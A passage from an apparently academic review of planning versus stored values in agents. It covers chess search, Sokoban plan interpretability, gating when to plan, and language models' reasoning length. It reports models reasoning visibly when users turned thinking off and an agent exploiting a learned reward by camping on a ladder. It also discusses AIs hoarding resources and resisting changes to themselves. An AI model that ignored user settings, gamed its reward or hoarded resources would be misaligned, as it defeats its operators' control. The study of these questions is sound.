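Search can also fail even when the model and the values are accurate. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states where one action out of ten leads forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. The only reward is at the end of the chain. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences of three actions has a 63% chance of finding the one that stays on the chain. With sequences of ten actions, the chance is about one in ten million. An agent that took the action with the highest stored value would go the right way every time. Real planners draw some of their candidates from a trained policy, so they waste far fewer samples, but the example helps explain why they look only about three steps ahead.

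The two studies differ on how much TD-MPC2 gains from planning. Wang and colleagues found a wide gap between the planner and the network on the running dog and running humanoid tasks, while Chang and colleagues report gains of only 23 and 67 points on these tasks, where the maximum is about 1,000. The studies probably measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared the planner and the network inside one agent, whose experience comes from the planner. Chang and colleagues seem to have compared TD-MPC2 with a version that never planned, even in training, so its network learned from the results of its own actions and could correct its own mistakes. If this is right, an agent trained with a planner can depend heavily on it, even when an agent trained without one would perform almost as well.

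### Chess with and without search

Chess programs gain much more from search at the moment of choice. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a program from scratch in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Like MuZero, the program searches during games against itself and trains its network on the results, but it is given the rules of chess. Braun then tested the network with different amounts of search against Stockfish, whose own search was limited.

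Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated D points above an opponent can expect an average score of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above | Expected score against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (policy only) | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 75% |
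| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 69% |

Each tenfold increase in search brings a smaller gain than the one before, even though it takes more computation. It can therefore help to vary the amount of search from move to move, as some systems learn to do, including the one in *Finding the Time to Think* (2026).

The individual gains are uncertain because each match had only 100 games. At 100 searches per move, Braun's two matches gave ratings of 2,328 and 2,456, a difference almost as large as the last gain in the table. The program also explored more lines at once in the longer searches, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth. The overall pattern of shrinking gains is more reliable, because it also appears when the ratings come from the other match at each level. The tenfold steps then add 495, 245 and 179 points.

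Better stored knowledge can replace a lot of search. Braun trained a second network to imitate the first with about a thirteenth as many adjustable parameters. The small network reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the large one reached 2,925 with 1,000, so the small network needed roughly a hundred times as much search to play about as well. Each of its searches is quicker, but the comparison shows that the quality of the cached evaluations at the end of each line matters as much as the length of the lines.

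Much larger networks play chess well without search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a DeepMind network with 270 million parameters reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on Lichess by learning a value function. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone.

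These ratings aren't directly comparable with Braun's. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the 270-million-parameter network at 2,505 in tests against Stockfish, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that the rating of one such network varies by about 600 points depending on whether it plays people or programs.

Even strong networks gain from search. *CHSM8* cites a program whose rating rose from 1,687 to 2,001 when it used its own search, though each move took about 30 times as long. The Leela developers put their networks inside a full search engine for competition, and *Chessformer* (2026) reports that versions with a 191-million-parameter network won several tournaments that included Stockfish.

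Two features of the tasks probably explain much of the difference between the chess results and the control results. Chess positions are so varied that a player soon reaches one that no training game covered, while running on flat ground repeats the same few movements. A single bad move can also lose a chess game, whereas a runner can correct a slightly wrong step with the next one. No experiment in these studies varied the two features separately.

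### Plans inside an agent with no planner

In all these experiments, the search is a separate procedure that calls the network, so a researcher can turn it off. A network could also learn to do something like search within its own computation.

Arthur Guez and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019 with an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The agent has no separate model or search procedure, and it learned only from reward. But it plays as well as agents that search, and it solves more puzzles if it has extra time before its first move. Its network keeps a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates this memory three times before each move and carries it over to the next.

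Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in this memory. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute weighted sums of a network's internal numbers, to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible values, the four directions and "never". A probe received only the 32 numbers for its own square and had 160 adjustable weights, far too few to solve a puzzle itself, yet it predicted the agent's future moves much better than a probe given the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

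The routes also changed as a plan would. In some puzzles the agent first marked out a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one because something blocked the way. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the routes in its memory matched its later behaviour more closely with each update.

A network might hold information about its future moves without using it to choose them. To test this, Bush and colleagues changed the memory. Each answer k has a vector of weights w_k in the probe, and adding it to the memory of a square,

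g′ = g + w_k

pushes the network towards "believing" that answer. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route, and how often it did so when the researchers added random vectors of a similar size.

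| Layer | Agent's own route, probe vector | Agent's own route, random vector | Box's route, probe vector | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the agent's own route are strong evidence that the routes in its memory guide its behaviour. The result for boxes in the first layer is weaker evidence, because random vectors also worked about a third of the time and their success varied a lot. Each set of 200 puzzles contained only 25 designs, each in eight orientations.

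Bush and colleagues found that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point in training when the probes could read its routes well. This would be expected if the routes are plans, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the timing alone is weak evidence that they are.

### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of a network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In many of them, a high number means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The 59 channels that carry such information are called path channels. Erasing what these 59 had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles the network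 solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the larger drop.

The network builds its routes as follows:

1. Small filters detect boxes, targets and the agent, and mark the first squares of possible routes next to them.
2. Other filters extend each route from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The filters that continue straight on are stronger than the ones that turn, so a route turns mainly when it can't go further.
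3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a route and erase it, which leaves room for another.
4. Where two routes would move a box in different directions, each one weakens the other until a single direction remains.

The extending filters encode what a push does, because they mark the square where the box would end up. The network therefore learned part of a model of the game, although it was not explicitly trained to. Taufeeque and colleagues improved the network by making these filters 1.4 times as strong. It had trained on 10×10 boards, but after this change it solved a puzzle on a 40×40 board.

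The network prefers short routes because they connect first. Its training reward subtracts 0.1 points for every step, but the numbers in the path channels don't measure length. As a simplified example, suppose each end of a route grows by one square per update. A route of 8 squares joins up after four updates and a route of 14 after seven, by which time the short route has already suppressed the long one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

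Taufeeque and colleagues also criticize the earlier probes for giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. In a test on 10,000 moves, they tried to make the agent take a different action. Changing the box channels directly worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when they used a probe. For the channels that show the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The main finding of Bush and colleagues still stands, because the difference for boxes is small. But the large difference for the agent's movement shows that a probe can read a plan accurately without finding the part of the memory that the network acts on. Taufeeque and colleagues studied one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others.

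### What counts as planning inside a network

Researchers have usually reserved the word "planning" for agents that consult an explicit model of the world, as MuZero does, which excludes the Sokoban agent. Bush and colleagues use a broader definition, in which an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. The Sokoban agent meets all three conditions, though evaluation is the least certain. The evidence for evaluation is that the network drops blocked routes and that negative numbers spread back along them.

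Some systems fall between a network and an explicit search. The planner in *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) predicts a course of events with a learned rollout instead of searching over candidate sequences, and is 1.9 to 16.5 times faster than a search-based planner. Whether this counts as planning or as a very good policy is partly a matter of definition. It is more useful to ask what the agent computes when it acts and what it has stored.

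Removing explicit search doesn't show how much an agent plans. The Sokoban agent has no search procedure to remove, so this test would detect no planning. With MuZero, turning off the search leaves the network's own computation running. Search during testing added little to MuZero's score in Sokoban. The policy may have stored enough good moves, or it may have learned to look ahead for itself. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a second kind of Sokoban network, which has a fixed series of layers, so this possibility isn't limited to networks that update a memory repeatedly. They also cite work by Erik Jenner and colleagues that found signs of look-ahead in a chess network. The 1,658 points that Braun's program earns without search may therefore include some planning.

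The experiment measures how much additional search improves the choices of a given network with its stored values. The gain can be near zero because the network already looks ahead, or negative because the stored values lead the search to worse choices. A network that looks three moves ahead would also benefit from a search that looks ten moves ahead, so a large gain doesn't show that the network on its own only recalls moves.

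Giving a network more time to compute before it acts is a better test of planning, where the design allows it. Showing the Sokoban agent the first board ten times before it moves raises its success rate by 4.7%, which a plain look-up would not explain. Changing the network's internal state and observing its behaviour, as both Sokoban studies did, is a stronger test. Both methods can miss forms of planning that nobody thought to look for.

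The outcome devaluation test would also misclassify this agent. Its filters start routes at targets because training rewarded it for putting boxes there. If a designer decided that one of the four targets no longer counted, nothing on the board would show the change. The agent would still plan a new and efficient route to the worthless target, just as an overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever. Under the test, this behavior would count as a habit, although the agent planned every push. The agent has stored its goal, but it calculates the value of each square along the route anew for every puzzle.

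## AI systems that choose when to plan

The ablations in the last section switched a planner on or off for a whole test. A working system could instead plan only at the steps where planning helps. It would need a gate, which is a rule or small network that determines at each step whether to plan.

### A gate that measures unfamiliarity

Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, added a gate to TD-MPC2, the agent that controls simulated bodies, and called the result Fast-TD-MPC. They left the agent's model and planner unchanged and trained a small network to copy the planner's actions. They then let the network act alone and recorded the states it visited. If z is the agent's internal description of its current state, the gate computes

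g(z) = (z − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − m)

where m is the average of the recorded states and C describes how they vary. This is a squared distance that counts a deviation for more if the states rarely vary in that direction. With a single feature that averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 16 gives (6/2)² = 9. If g(z) is above a threshold, the agent plans. Otherwise it takes the copied action.

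The table gives results on 39 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. With the threshold at the 75th percentile, three quarters of the states that the network reaches alone score below it, but the agent planned on 40% of steps. This is presumably because planning led it to states that the network seldom reaches alone. Under the fixed schedules, the agent plans at regular intervals regardless of the state.

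| How the agent chooses | Steps planned | Average score | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 100% | 820 | 27.3 ms |
| Copied policy alone | 0% | 623 | 1.6 ms |
| Gate, 75th percentile | 40% | 823 | 12.2 ms |
| Fixed schedule | 50% | 813 | 14.4 ms |
| Fixed schedule | 33% | 782 | 10.1 ms |
| Gate, 90th percentile | 18% | 785 | 6.5 ms |
| Fixed schedule | 20% | 743 | 6.6 ms |
| Gate, 95th percentile | 8% | 745 | 3.8 ms |
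| Fixed schedule | 10% | 699 | 4.0 ms |

The gated agent matched the planner in less than half the time, but most of its gain over the copied policy comes from planning on some steps, regardless of which ones. Interpolation between the two nearest schedules suggests that a schedule taking 12.2 ms would score about 797. That would recover about 174 of the 200 points that separate the gated agent from the copied policy, and the gate would add the other 26. The gate contributes a larger share when there is less time for planning: 42 of the 162 points gained over the copied policy at about 6.5 ms, and 46 of 122 at about 4 ms. The margins of error on these averages are 55 points or more, but they largely reflect differences between tasks. Every method faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise.

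On other sets of tasks the gate added little or nothing. On 50 tasks with a robot arm, the copied policy alone succeeded 87% of the time and the planner 84%, yet the gate at the 75th percentile planned on 66% of steps. On ten tasks with a simulated human hand, a schedule that planned on one step in ten matched the planner's success rate of 40%, while the gate at the 90th percentile planned on 60% of steps and succeeded 37% of the time.

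The 2011 model of Keramati and colleagues helps explain these failures. In that model, an agent plans when its cached values are uncertain, the options are close in value and taking time to plan sacrifices little reward. Fast-TD-MPC's gate considers only something like uncertainty, with a threshold its designers set. Planning doesn't always improve the action in an unfamiliar state. Goh and colleagues also tried a gate that counts a state as familiar only if the copied policy earned at least as much reward there as the planner averages at that point in the task. On the hand tasks, one version of this gate matched the plain gate's 39% success rate while taking 15.7 ms a step instead of 31.4 ms.

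The check takes about 0.2 ms, less than 1% of the planner's 26 ms, so the regress of deciding whether to decide has little practical effect here. Cutting the planner's candidate sequences from 512 to 64 was no substitute for the gate. The time per step barely changed, because most of it is the graphics processor's fixed overhead, and the score fell to 639. The 2011 model's choice between full planning and none looks unrealistic for people but suits this hardware.

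### Planning more when disturbed

Goh and colleagues then disturbed the agents in five ways at once. They added noise to the agent's observations and actions, changed gravity slightly, pushed the body at random moments and kicked it once or twice per episode. On the Control Suite, the planner's score fell by a quarter, to 616, and the copied policy's by about a third, to 405. With the gate at the 90th percentile, the agent planned on 45% of steps, up from 18%, and scored 586. In one episode, a kick pushed the agent's state over the threshold, and the agent planned for several steps before returning to copied actions.

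Under these disturbances, a schedule that planned on half the steps did almost as well as the gate, scoring 577 at 14.5 ms a step against the gate's 586 at 13.6 ms. The gate's advantage is its speed in calm conditions, where it took only 6.5 ms a step at the same setting while the schedule still took 14.4 ms. On the robot-arm tasks, disturbance raised the gate's planning from 39% to 82% of steps, with very little benefit. The gate succeeded 49% of the time, against 47% for the copied policy and 51% for the planner.

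The gate responds only after the agent has reached an unusual state. Goh and colleagues suggest that a gate could use the agent's model to predict such states and start planning earlier. They tested the gate only in simulation.

### A gate that learns from reward

A gate can also learn from experience when planning is worthwhile. In *When to Plan*, Adam Labiosa and Josiah Hanna trained one for tasks in which an agent must reach a goal quickly. At each decision, the agent can take one action from a fast policy, or run a search and carry out the resulting k-step plan without making new observations. Every action subtracts 1 point, and a k-step plan subtracts another αk for the time spent searching, with α usually set at 0.5. At that setting, a 10-step plan loses 15 points, so it is worthwhile only if the fast policy would need more than 15 steps to make the same progress.

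The fast policy consists of four neural networks that learned to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. The gate estimates their reliability from how much they disagree. For tasks with a few possible moves, it uses the entropy of their averaged move probabilities, which is 0 if all four are sure of the same move and rises as they disagree. The gate receives this number, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice for each of the last four decisions. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, trains the gate to lose as few points as possible.

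| Task | Learned gate | Always the fast policy | Best single plan length | Decisions where the gate chose the fast policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 | 44% |
| Fetching a key to open a door | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 | 51% |
| Steering around obstacles | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | 20% |

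The learned gate did best on every task, though only by a small margin on two. Each rival in the table always uses the same option, so the comparison doesn't show how well a fixed mixture would do. Labiosa and Hanna tested what the gate contributes by withholding information from it. Without the networks' disagreement, the average over the five tasks fell from −24.1 to −36.8, and without the history of recent decisions it fell to −43.5. Most of the drop from withholding the disagreement came from box pushing, where one wrong push can make the task impossible.

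The gate also responded to changes in the task much as the theories of arbitration predict. It planned less when planning subtracted more points, though the mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same, so it seems to have learned when to plan but not how far ahead. When Labiosa and Hanna made the results of actions slightly random, the share of fast choices rose from about 45% to 70%, mainly because the agent stopped making long plans, which it would have had to carry out blindly.

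This gate resembles Callaway's learned metalevel policies. It learns from total reward minus the time spent planning, so its choices reflect both the benefit of planning and the time it takes, although it doesn't compute the value of a computation at each step. It shares a weakness with the 2011 model, because four networks that learned from the same examples can agree on a wrong action.

In a further experiment on three of the tasks, the networks kept learning from the plans that the gate requested. As they improved, the gate requested fewer plans and finally none. This is the shift from planning to habit that both the 2005 and the 2011 model describe, produced here by practice on recurring tasks. Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether the gate would return to planning if the networks got worse. They also gave the planner a perfect model and tasks that did not change while it searched, which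 makes planning look better than it would be in most real settings.

### Language models that choose how long to reason

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more time and computation, as search does for a planner. Many do this even for easy questions.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small reasoning model to begin each response by naming one of three modes: answer at once, reason briefly or reason at length. It learned from mathematics problems with checkable answers. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a right answer that used L tokens earned

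1.3 × 0.99984ᴸ for answering at once

1.2 × 0.99994ᴸ for brief reasoning

1 for long reasoning

With these numbers, answering at once earns the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, and brief reasoning does up to about 3,000. Suppose 1,000 tokens of brief reasoning would solve a problem 60% of the time and long reasoning 80%. The brief mode then earns 0.6 × 1.13 = 0.68 on average and the long mode 0.80, so the model should reason at length. If brief reasoning solved the problem 75% of the time, it would earn 0.85, and the model should choose it instead. The reward therefore weighs the chance of a better answer against the length of the reasoning, as the value of computation does, and the model learns which mode to choose without calculating either quantity.

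Training a model to choose when to plan is unstable, because a mode with a small advantage gets more practice and more reward until the model uses nothing else. Kassenaar and colleagues prevented this by marking answers in the brief mode wrong if they exceeded a length limit and by nudging the model towards modes it rarely used.

On 500 new problems, the trained model got 78.2% right with an average of 2,811 tokens, while the original got 79.6% right with 4,796. Kassenaar and colleagues also trained versions that always used one mode, which would need about 3,570 tokens, 27% more, to match the accuracy of the model that chooses. Choosing a mode for each problem therefore accounts for roughly 760 of the 1,985 tokens saved, and the rest comes from training the model to be briefer. The model used the long mode more on harder problems. Without retraining, it used 76% fewer tokens than the original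 on school arithmetic and 12% fewer on competition problems, which nearly all need long reasoning.

An earlier attempt failed on a number puzzle called Countdown, where the model collapsed to one mode within 50 training steps under every setting. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens whether the puzzle was easy or hard, and more reasoning didn't help with the puzzles the model got wrong. Because thinking longer didn't help, the model couldn't learn when to do it. People in the original two-step task similarly had little reason to plan.

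Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, tried to control both whether a model reasons and for how long. Before training, they recorded how often a reference model solved each problem and how many tokens it used on average. In training, a correct answer earns a bonus that shrinks as the reasoning gets longer. At the reference model's average length, 41% of the bonus is left on a problem that the reference model always solves, and 74% on one that it solves a third of the time. The trained model can therefore think longer about hard problems without losing as much of the bonus.

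On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share that the model solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, while its token use fell by 27.9%. On easier arithmetic problems, its token use rose from 590 to 1,052 and its success rate from 79.4% to 85.7%. The choice of how long to reason may not explain these gains. The competition set has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gain amounts to three problems. In the same tests, a model given ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training problems solved 58% of the competition set and used fewer tokens than the new method (8,473 versus 10,236).

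In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train only the first token of the response, which determines whether the model reasons or skips reasoning. They report that this takes about 2% of the training computation of earlier methods. Even before this step, a model that had learned both styles from examples had a preference for the short style that was a usable signal of when to skip reasoning. When Kim and colleagues used the short style for the 62 problems out of 500 where this preference was strongest, overall accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 83.6% for always reasoning. With 155 problems, it fell to 82.2%. Like the cache's standard deviation in the 2011 model, this signal helps only to the extent that the model's confidence is accurate.

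### Models that reason when told not to

Users can also set the amount of reasoning themselves. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested several models with such settings in *Thinking Inertia*. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that is on or off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash has "high" and "off", and Google's Gemini-3-Flash has "high" and "minimal". Kim and colleagues describe the routing inside services such as GPT-5 and Claude as opaque, so outsiders can't easily match it to a theory.

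Lei and colleagues asked whether such settings stop models from reasoning. They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They used another model to check whether the text around each answer contained a reasoning step, and its labels matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time.

| Type of question | Responses with reasoning, thinking turned off | Responses with reasoning, also told to answer directly |
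|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% |

Lei and colleagues call this persistence "thinking inertia", which suggests a habit. The instruction to answer directly works like outcome devaluation, because it makes reasoning unwelcome, and the model often reasons anyway. But the reasoning was useful on open-ended questions, where telling models to answer directly lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions stayed near 85%. When Lei and colleagues made four models start with the answer itself, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 84% to 33%. A model that reasons against instructions may be favoring a correct answer over a short one, and the experiment can't distinguish this from a habit.

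The form of a question also affects how often a model reasons visibly. Lei and colleagues gave one model the same mathematics questions in different forms, with thinking turned off. It reasoned visibly in 90% of responses when it had to produce the answer itself, 87% when the questions were multiple choice, and 37% when it only had to check a proposed answer. These figures cover only visible text, and a model can also compute something like intermediate steps internally.

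### What the fast route stores

The fast route in each of these systems stores actions or ways of answering, not estimates of what things are worth. In the locked-door task, the planner fetches the key because the route to the goal requires it, and the four networks fetch it because they learned to copy the planner. Neither needs to estimate the key's value. The language models' training method has no value function either. It makes whichever first token led to more reward more likely, so their gate is a stored policy for when to think, like the one people have according to the REINFORCE models in He and Lieder's study.

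Other parts of the system still use cached values. TD-MPC2's planner relies on them beyond its third step, and PPO uses cached estimates of future reward while training the gate.

A stored action, like a stored value, can go out of date. Suppose a simulated dog controlled by Fast-TD-MPC has learned to run but is now supposed to stand still. The copied policy would keep it running. The gate would not call the planner, even if someone had already given it the new goal, because the dog's states would be as familiar as before. A language model is less prone to this error because each question comes with its own goal and facts, which a stored way of answering can take into account.

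## Does limited compute force an agent to store the value of its means?

The people, firms and programs in earlier sections all reuse old results, but they store different things: estimates of reward, tendencies to act, routes, subgoals or ways of answering. These differences matter for the claim that a capable agent has to store the value of its means and act on it without consulting its ends. The argument for that claim has five steps:

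1. Every real agent has limited computation.
2. Planning from its final ends at every choice would take more computation than it is worth.
3. Some means, such as money or a bridge that every delivery crosses, recur in many plans.
4. An agent therefore does better if it stores something about those means.
5. What it stores is their value, and it acts on that value without consulting its ends.

The first three steps are hard to dispute as general statements. The fourth follows if the agent reuses the stored result often enough to save more effort than storing it took. The fifth does not follow from the others, and it combines two claims, that the agent stores a value and that it uses that value without checking it.

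### The case for wanting the means

An agent that wants something for its own sake doesn't have to work out why it is useful. Someone who enjoys fatty food eats enough without knowing what a calorie is. A person who ate only for health would have to work out at each meal how much energy the body needs and which foods supply it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, note that biologists often explain desires for food and play in a similar way. These desires seem to be inborn, although they are only indirectly related to genetic fitness, and wanting food and play directly speeds up learning.

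A second version of the argument relies on competition. It opposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could pursue almost any goal. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* imagines several AIs, one of which stops making paperclips. Without "the overhead of producing useless paper clips", it becomes better at surviving and eventually displaces the rest. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from 2026, adds that a goal like making paperclips takes computation to maintain. The agent has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and it has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. On this view, agents that seek intelligence and resources for their own sake avoid this work, so selection turns these means into ends.

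The best experimental support comes from an older paper, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), in which Sorg, Singh and Lewis asked whether a limited agent should have the same goal as its designer. In their first experiment, a simulated bird searches for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, so when the worm is farther away than that, every move looks equally good and the bird moves at random. Sorg and colleagues gave it an extra reward for actions it had not taken recently. For each planning depth, they searched for the best mix of this reward and the reward for eating worms.

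The extra reward made the bird search systematically, and it ate more worms. In some cases it did at least as well as a bird that looked two steps further ahead but had only the designer's reward. The extra reward made no difference at depth 0, because the bird did not plan, or at depth 8 or more, because the bird could see a worm from anywhere and already acted optimally.

A limited planner can therefore do better with a reward that differs from its designer's. But the benefit disappeared once the bird could plan far enough, and Sorg and colleagues expect the same to happen with other limits as agents approach the ideal. More planning doesn't remove every limit, though. In their second experiment, the bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it could see the worm only when standing on it and didn't remember where it had already looked. It ate almost nothing with the designer's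 reward alone and 0.0745 worms per step with the best internal reward, compared with 0.1153 for a bird that kept track of where it had looked.

Two features of these experiments weaken the support for the fifth step. First, the worm experiments added a reward for exploring, which is a means, but the bird still had a reward for eating. The designers chose the mix of the two rewards by simulating many agents and counting worms, so they checked the stored want against the end, even though the bird did not. Second, the bird in the first experiment put a value of zero at the end of its search, where other planners use a cached value. A cached value might have made the extra reward unnecessary, but this is uncertain because, in another experiment, an extra reward also helped an agent that learned cached values.

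### How much work the final goal adds

A page on Arbital edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the inference that an agent should drop its final end because planning takes computation. Suppose an agent wants paperclips. It needs matter, so it explores space. That requires building probes, which requires gathering materials in one place, which requires laying rails for a cart, and so on down many levels to moving a lever upward. At each level the agent has to avoid spoiling the plans above. An agent that wants to hoard resources for their own sake has to do nearly all of this too. It saves only the computation needed to check, at the top level, whether the resources can still become paperclips.

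Most of the agent's thinking goes into working out how to build probes and factories at all. If a plan had 25 levels and each needed an equal amount of checking, one more level would add 4% to the checking. Arbital argues that the agent should do the extra checking even if it took 5% more computation. A helper that hoarded resources more efficiently but never handed them back would be useless to the agent, however little computation the helper used.

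The page also gives the example of chess, where programmers have not found it most efficient to fill a program with separate urges, such as protecting the queen whatever happens later, and let them compete for each move. This fits the chess programs described earlier. Although those programs rely heavily on stored evaluations, the evaluations estimate how good a position is for winning, so they remain tied to that goal.

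*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that an agent can gather resources without wanting them for their own sake, but argues that this doesn't show which agents survive. Even a small overhead can matter in a long competition. If two agents grow exponentially and one grows 5% more slowly, it will be about 71% as large as its rival when the rival has grown a thousandfold, and about half as large when the rival has grown a millionfold. It is unknown whether the overhead is anywhere near 5% or stays constant. An agent that cares about paperclips could also anticipate the competition and delay making any until it ended.

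The essay's concern about changing concepts is harder to answer, because nobody has measured how much work it takes to keep a goal meaningful as an agent learns. According to the essay, its view would lose support if capable models kept to their literal training targets through large changes in how they understand the world. Competition among agents is an extra assumption. Even if competition favours agents that want resources for their own sake, that doesn't show that limited computation forces any particular agent to do so.

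### What a stored value leaves out

An agent that wants the key in the hallway only to open doors has reason not to bend the key, break the lock or leave the key where it will be hard to find tomorrow. If several agents share the goal of opening doors, each also has reason to leave the key where the others expect it. An agent that wants the key for its own sake has none of these reasons. Goals that serve a larger goal come with constraints against spoiling the rest of the plan, and an agent loses these constraints if it stores only a number for the value of the means.

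Suppose the agent can walk to the hook and lift the key off for 3 points of effort, or knock the hook off the wall from a distance for 1 point. Knocking it down bends the key half the time, and a bent key opens nothing. An agent that values having the key at 6 scores lifting it off at 3 and knocking the hook down at 5, so it knocks the hook down. That method is really worth only 2, because half the time the key is worthless.

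The stored 6 was correct for keys the agent had lifted off the hook, but it fails for a method the agent had not used when it learned the value. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives a similar example: someone who needs to get into a car could rip off the door with a steam shovel, but people don't do this because they remember that they want to drive the car afterwards. A caching agent could learn a separate value for holding a bent key, but only after bending some keys, and it would need another value for every other way of getting the key that spoils its use.

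### When a means becomes an end

Marklund and colleagues show how badly an agent can do when its reward confuses means with ends. In their three-state example, the agent earns nothing in the common state and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then reaches the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

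Suppose M is 100 and the wait averages 100 steps. A full round then averages 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step, the highest rate any agent can achieve. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal forever gets the lowest rate, −1 per step.

The value of each state, as opposed to its reward, measures how much better off an optimal agent is there than in the common state. The instrumental goal has a high value, 97.1, because the 100 points are only one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

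(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β is more than 0 and at most 1. The table uses a β of 3%:

| State | Reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Under the mixed reward, a full round earns about 1.0 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.9. An agent that maximises the mixed reward therefore stays there and loses 1 point of true reward per step. With these numbers, any degree of mixing above about 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of mixing, however small, the same thing happens once the reward is large enough and the wait long enough.

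The same mixing can arise when an AI system learns a reward function from people's choices. A common method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also consider where each clip leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way and each clip is a single step, the method learns the value of each state plus a constant, and does not learn the reward separately. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

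They describe an agent trained on a learned reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent could collect the real reward only once, but could collect the learned reward on the ladder at every step. They expect trouble where high-reward states are hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding state is easy to occupy. Their theorems about severe loss cover only the three-state example, and they say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems.

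This is strong evidence that treating a means as an end can be disastrous, but not that limited computation makes agents do it. The fault lies in the reward function, which the agents in the proofs maximise perfectly, so a better planner would get stuck more reliably.

The example also shows that an agent can store the value of a means without wanting the means. If the agent receives the true reward, it can use the values in the table as estimates of future reward. At the instrumental goal, staying and moving both lose 1 point now, but staying leads to a state worth 97.1 and moving leads to one worth 99.0, so the agent moves on. Storing the 97.1 does harm only when the agent also collects it, or a share of it, as reward at every step.

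For the same reason, designers can reward progress if they do it carefully. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that rewards the change in estimated value from one step to the next, without changing which policies are best. An agent in the hallway would gain 6 points for picking up the key and lose 6 for putting it back, so it would gain nothing by repeating the cycle or by standing still with the key.

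### The price of a check

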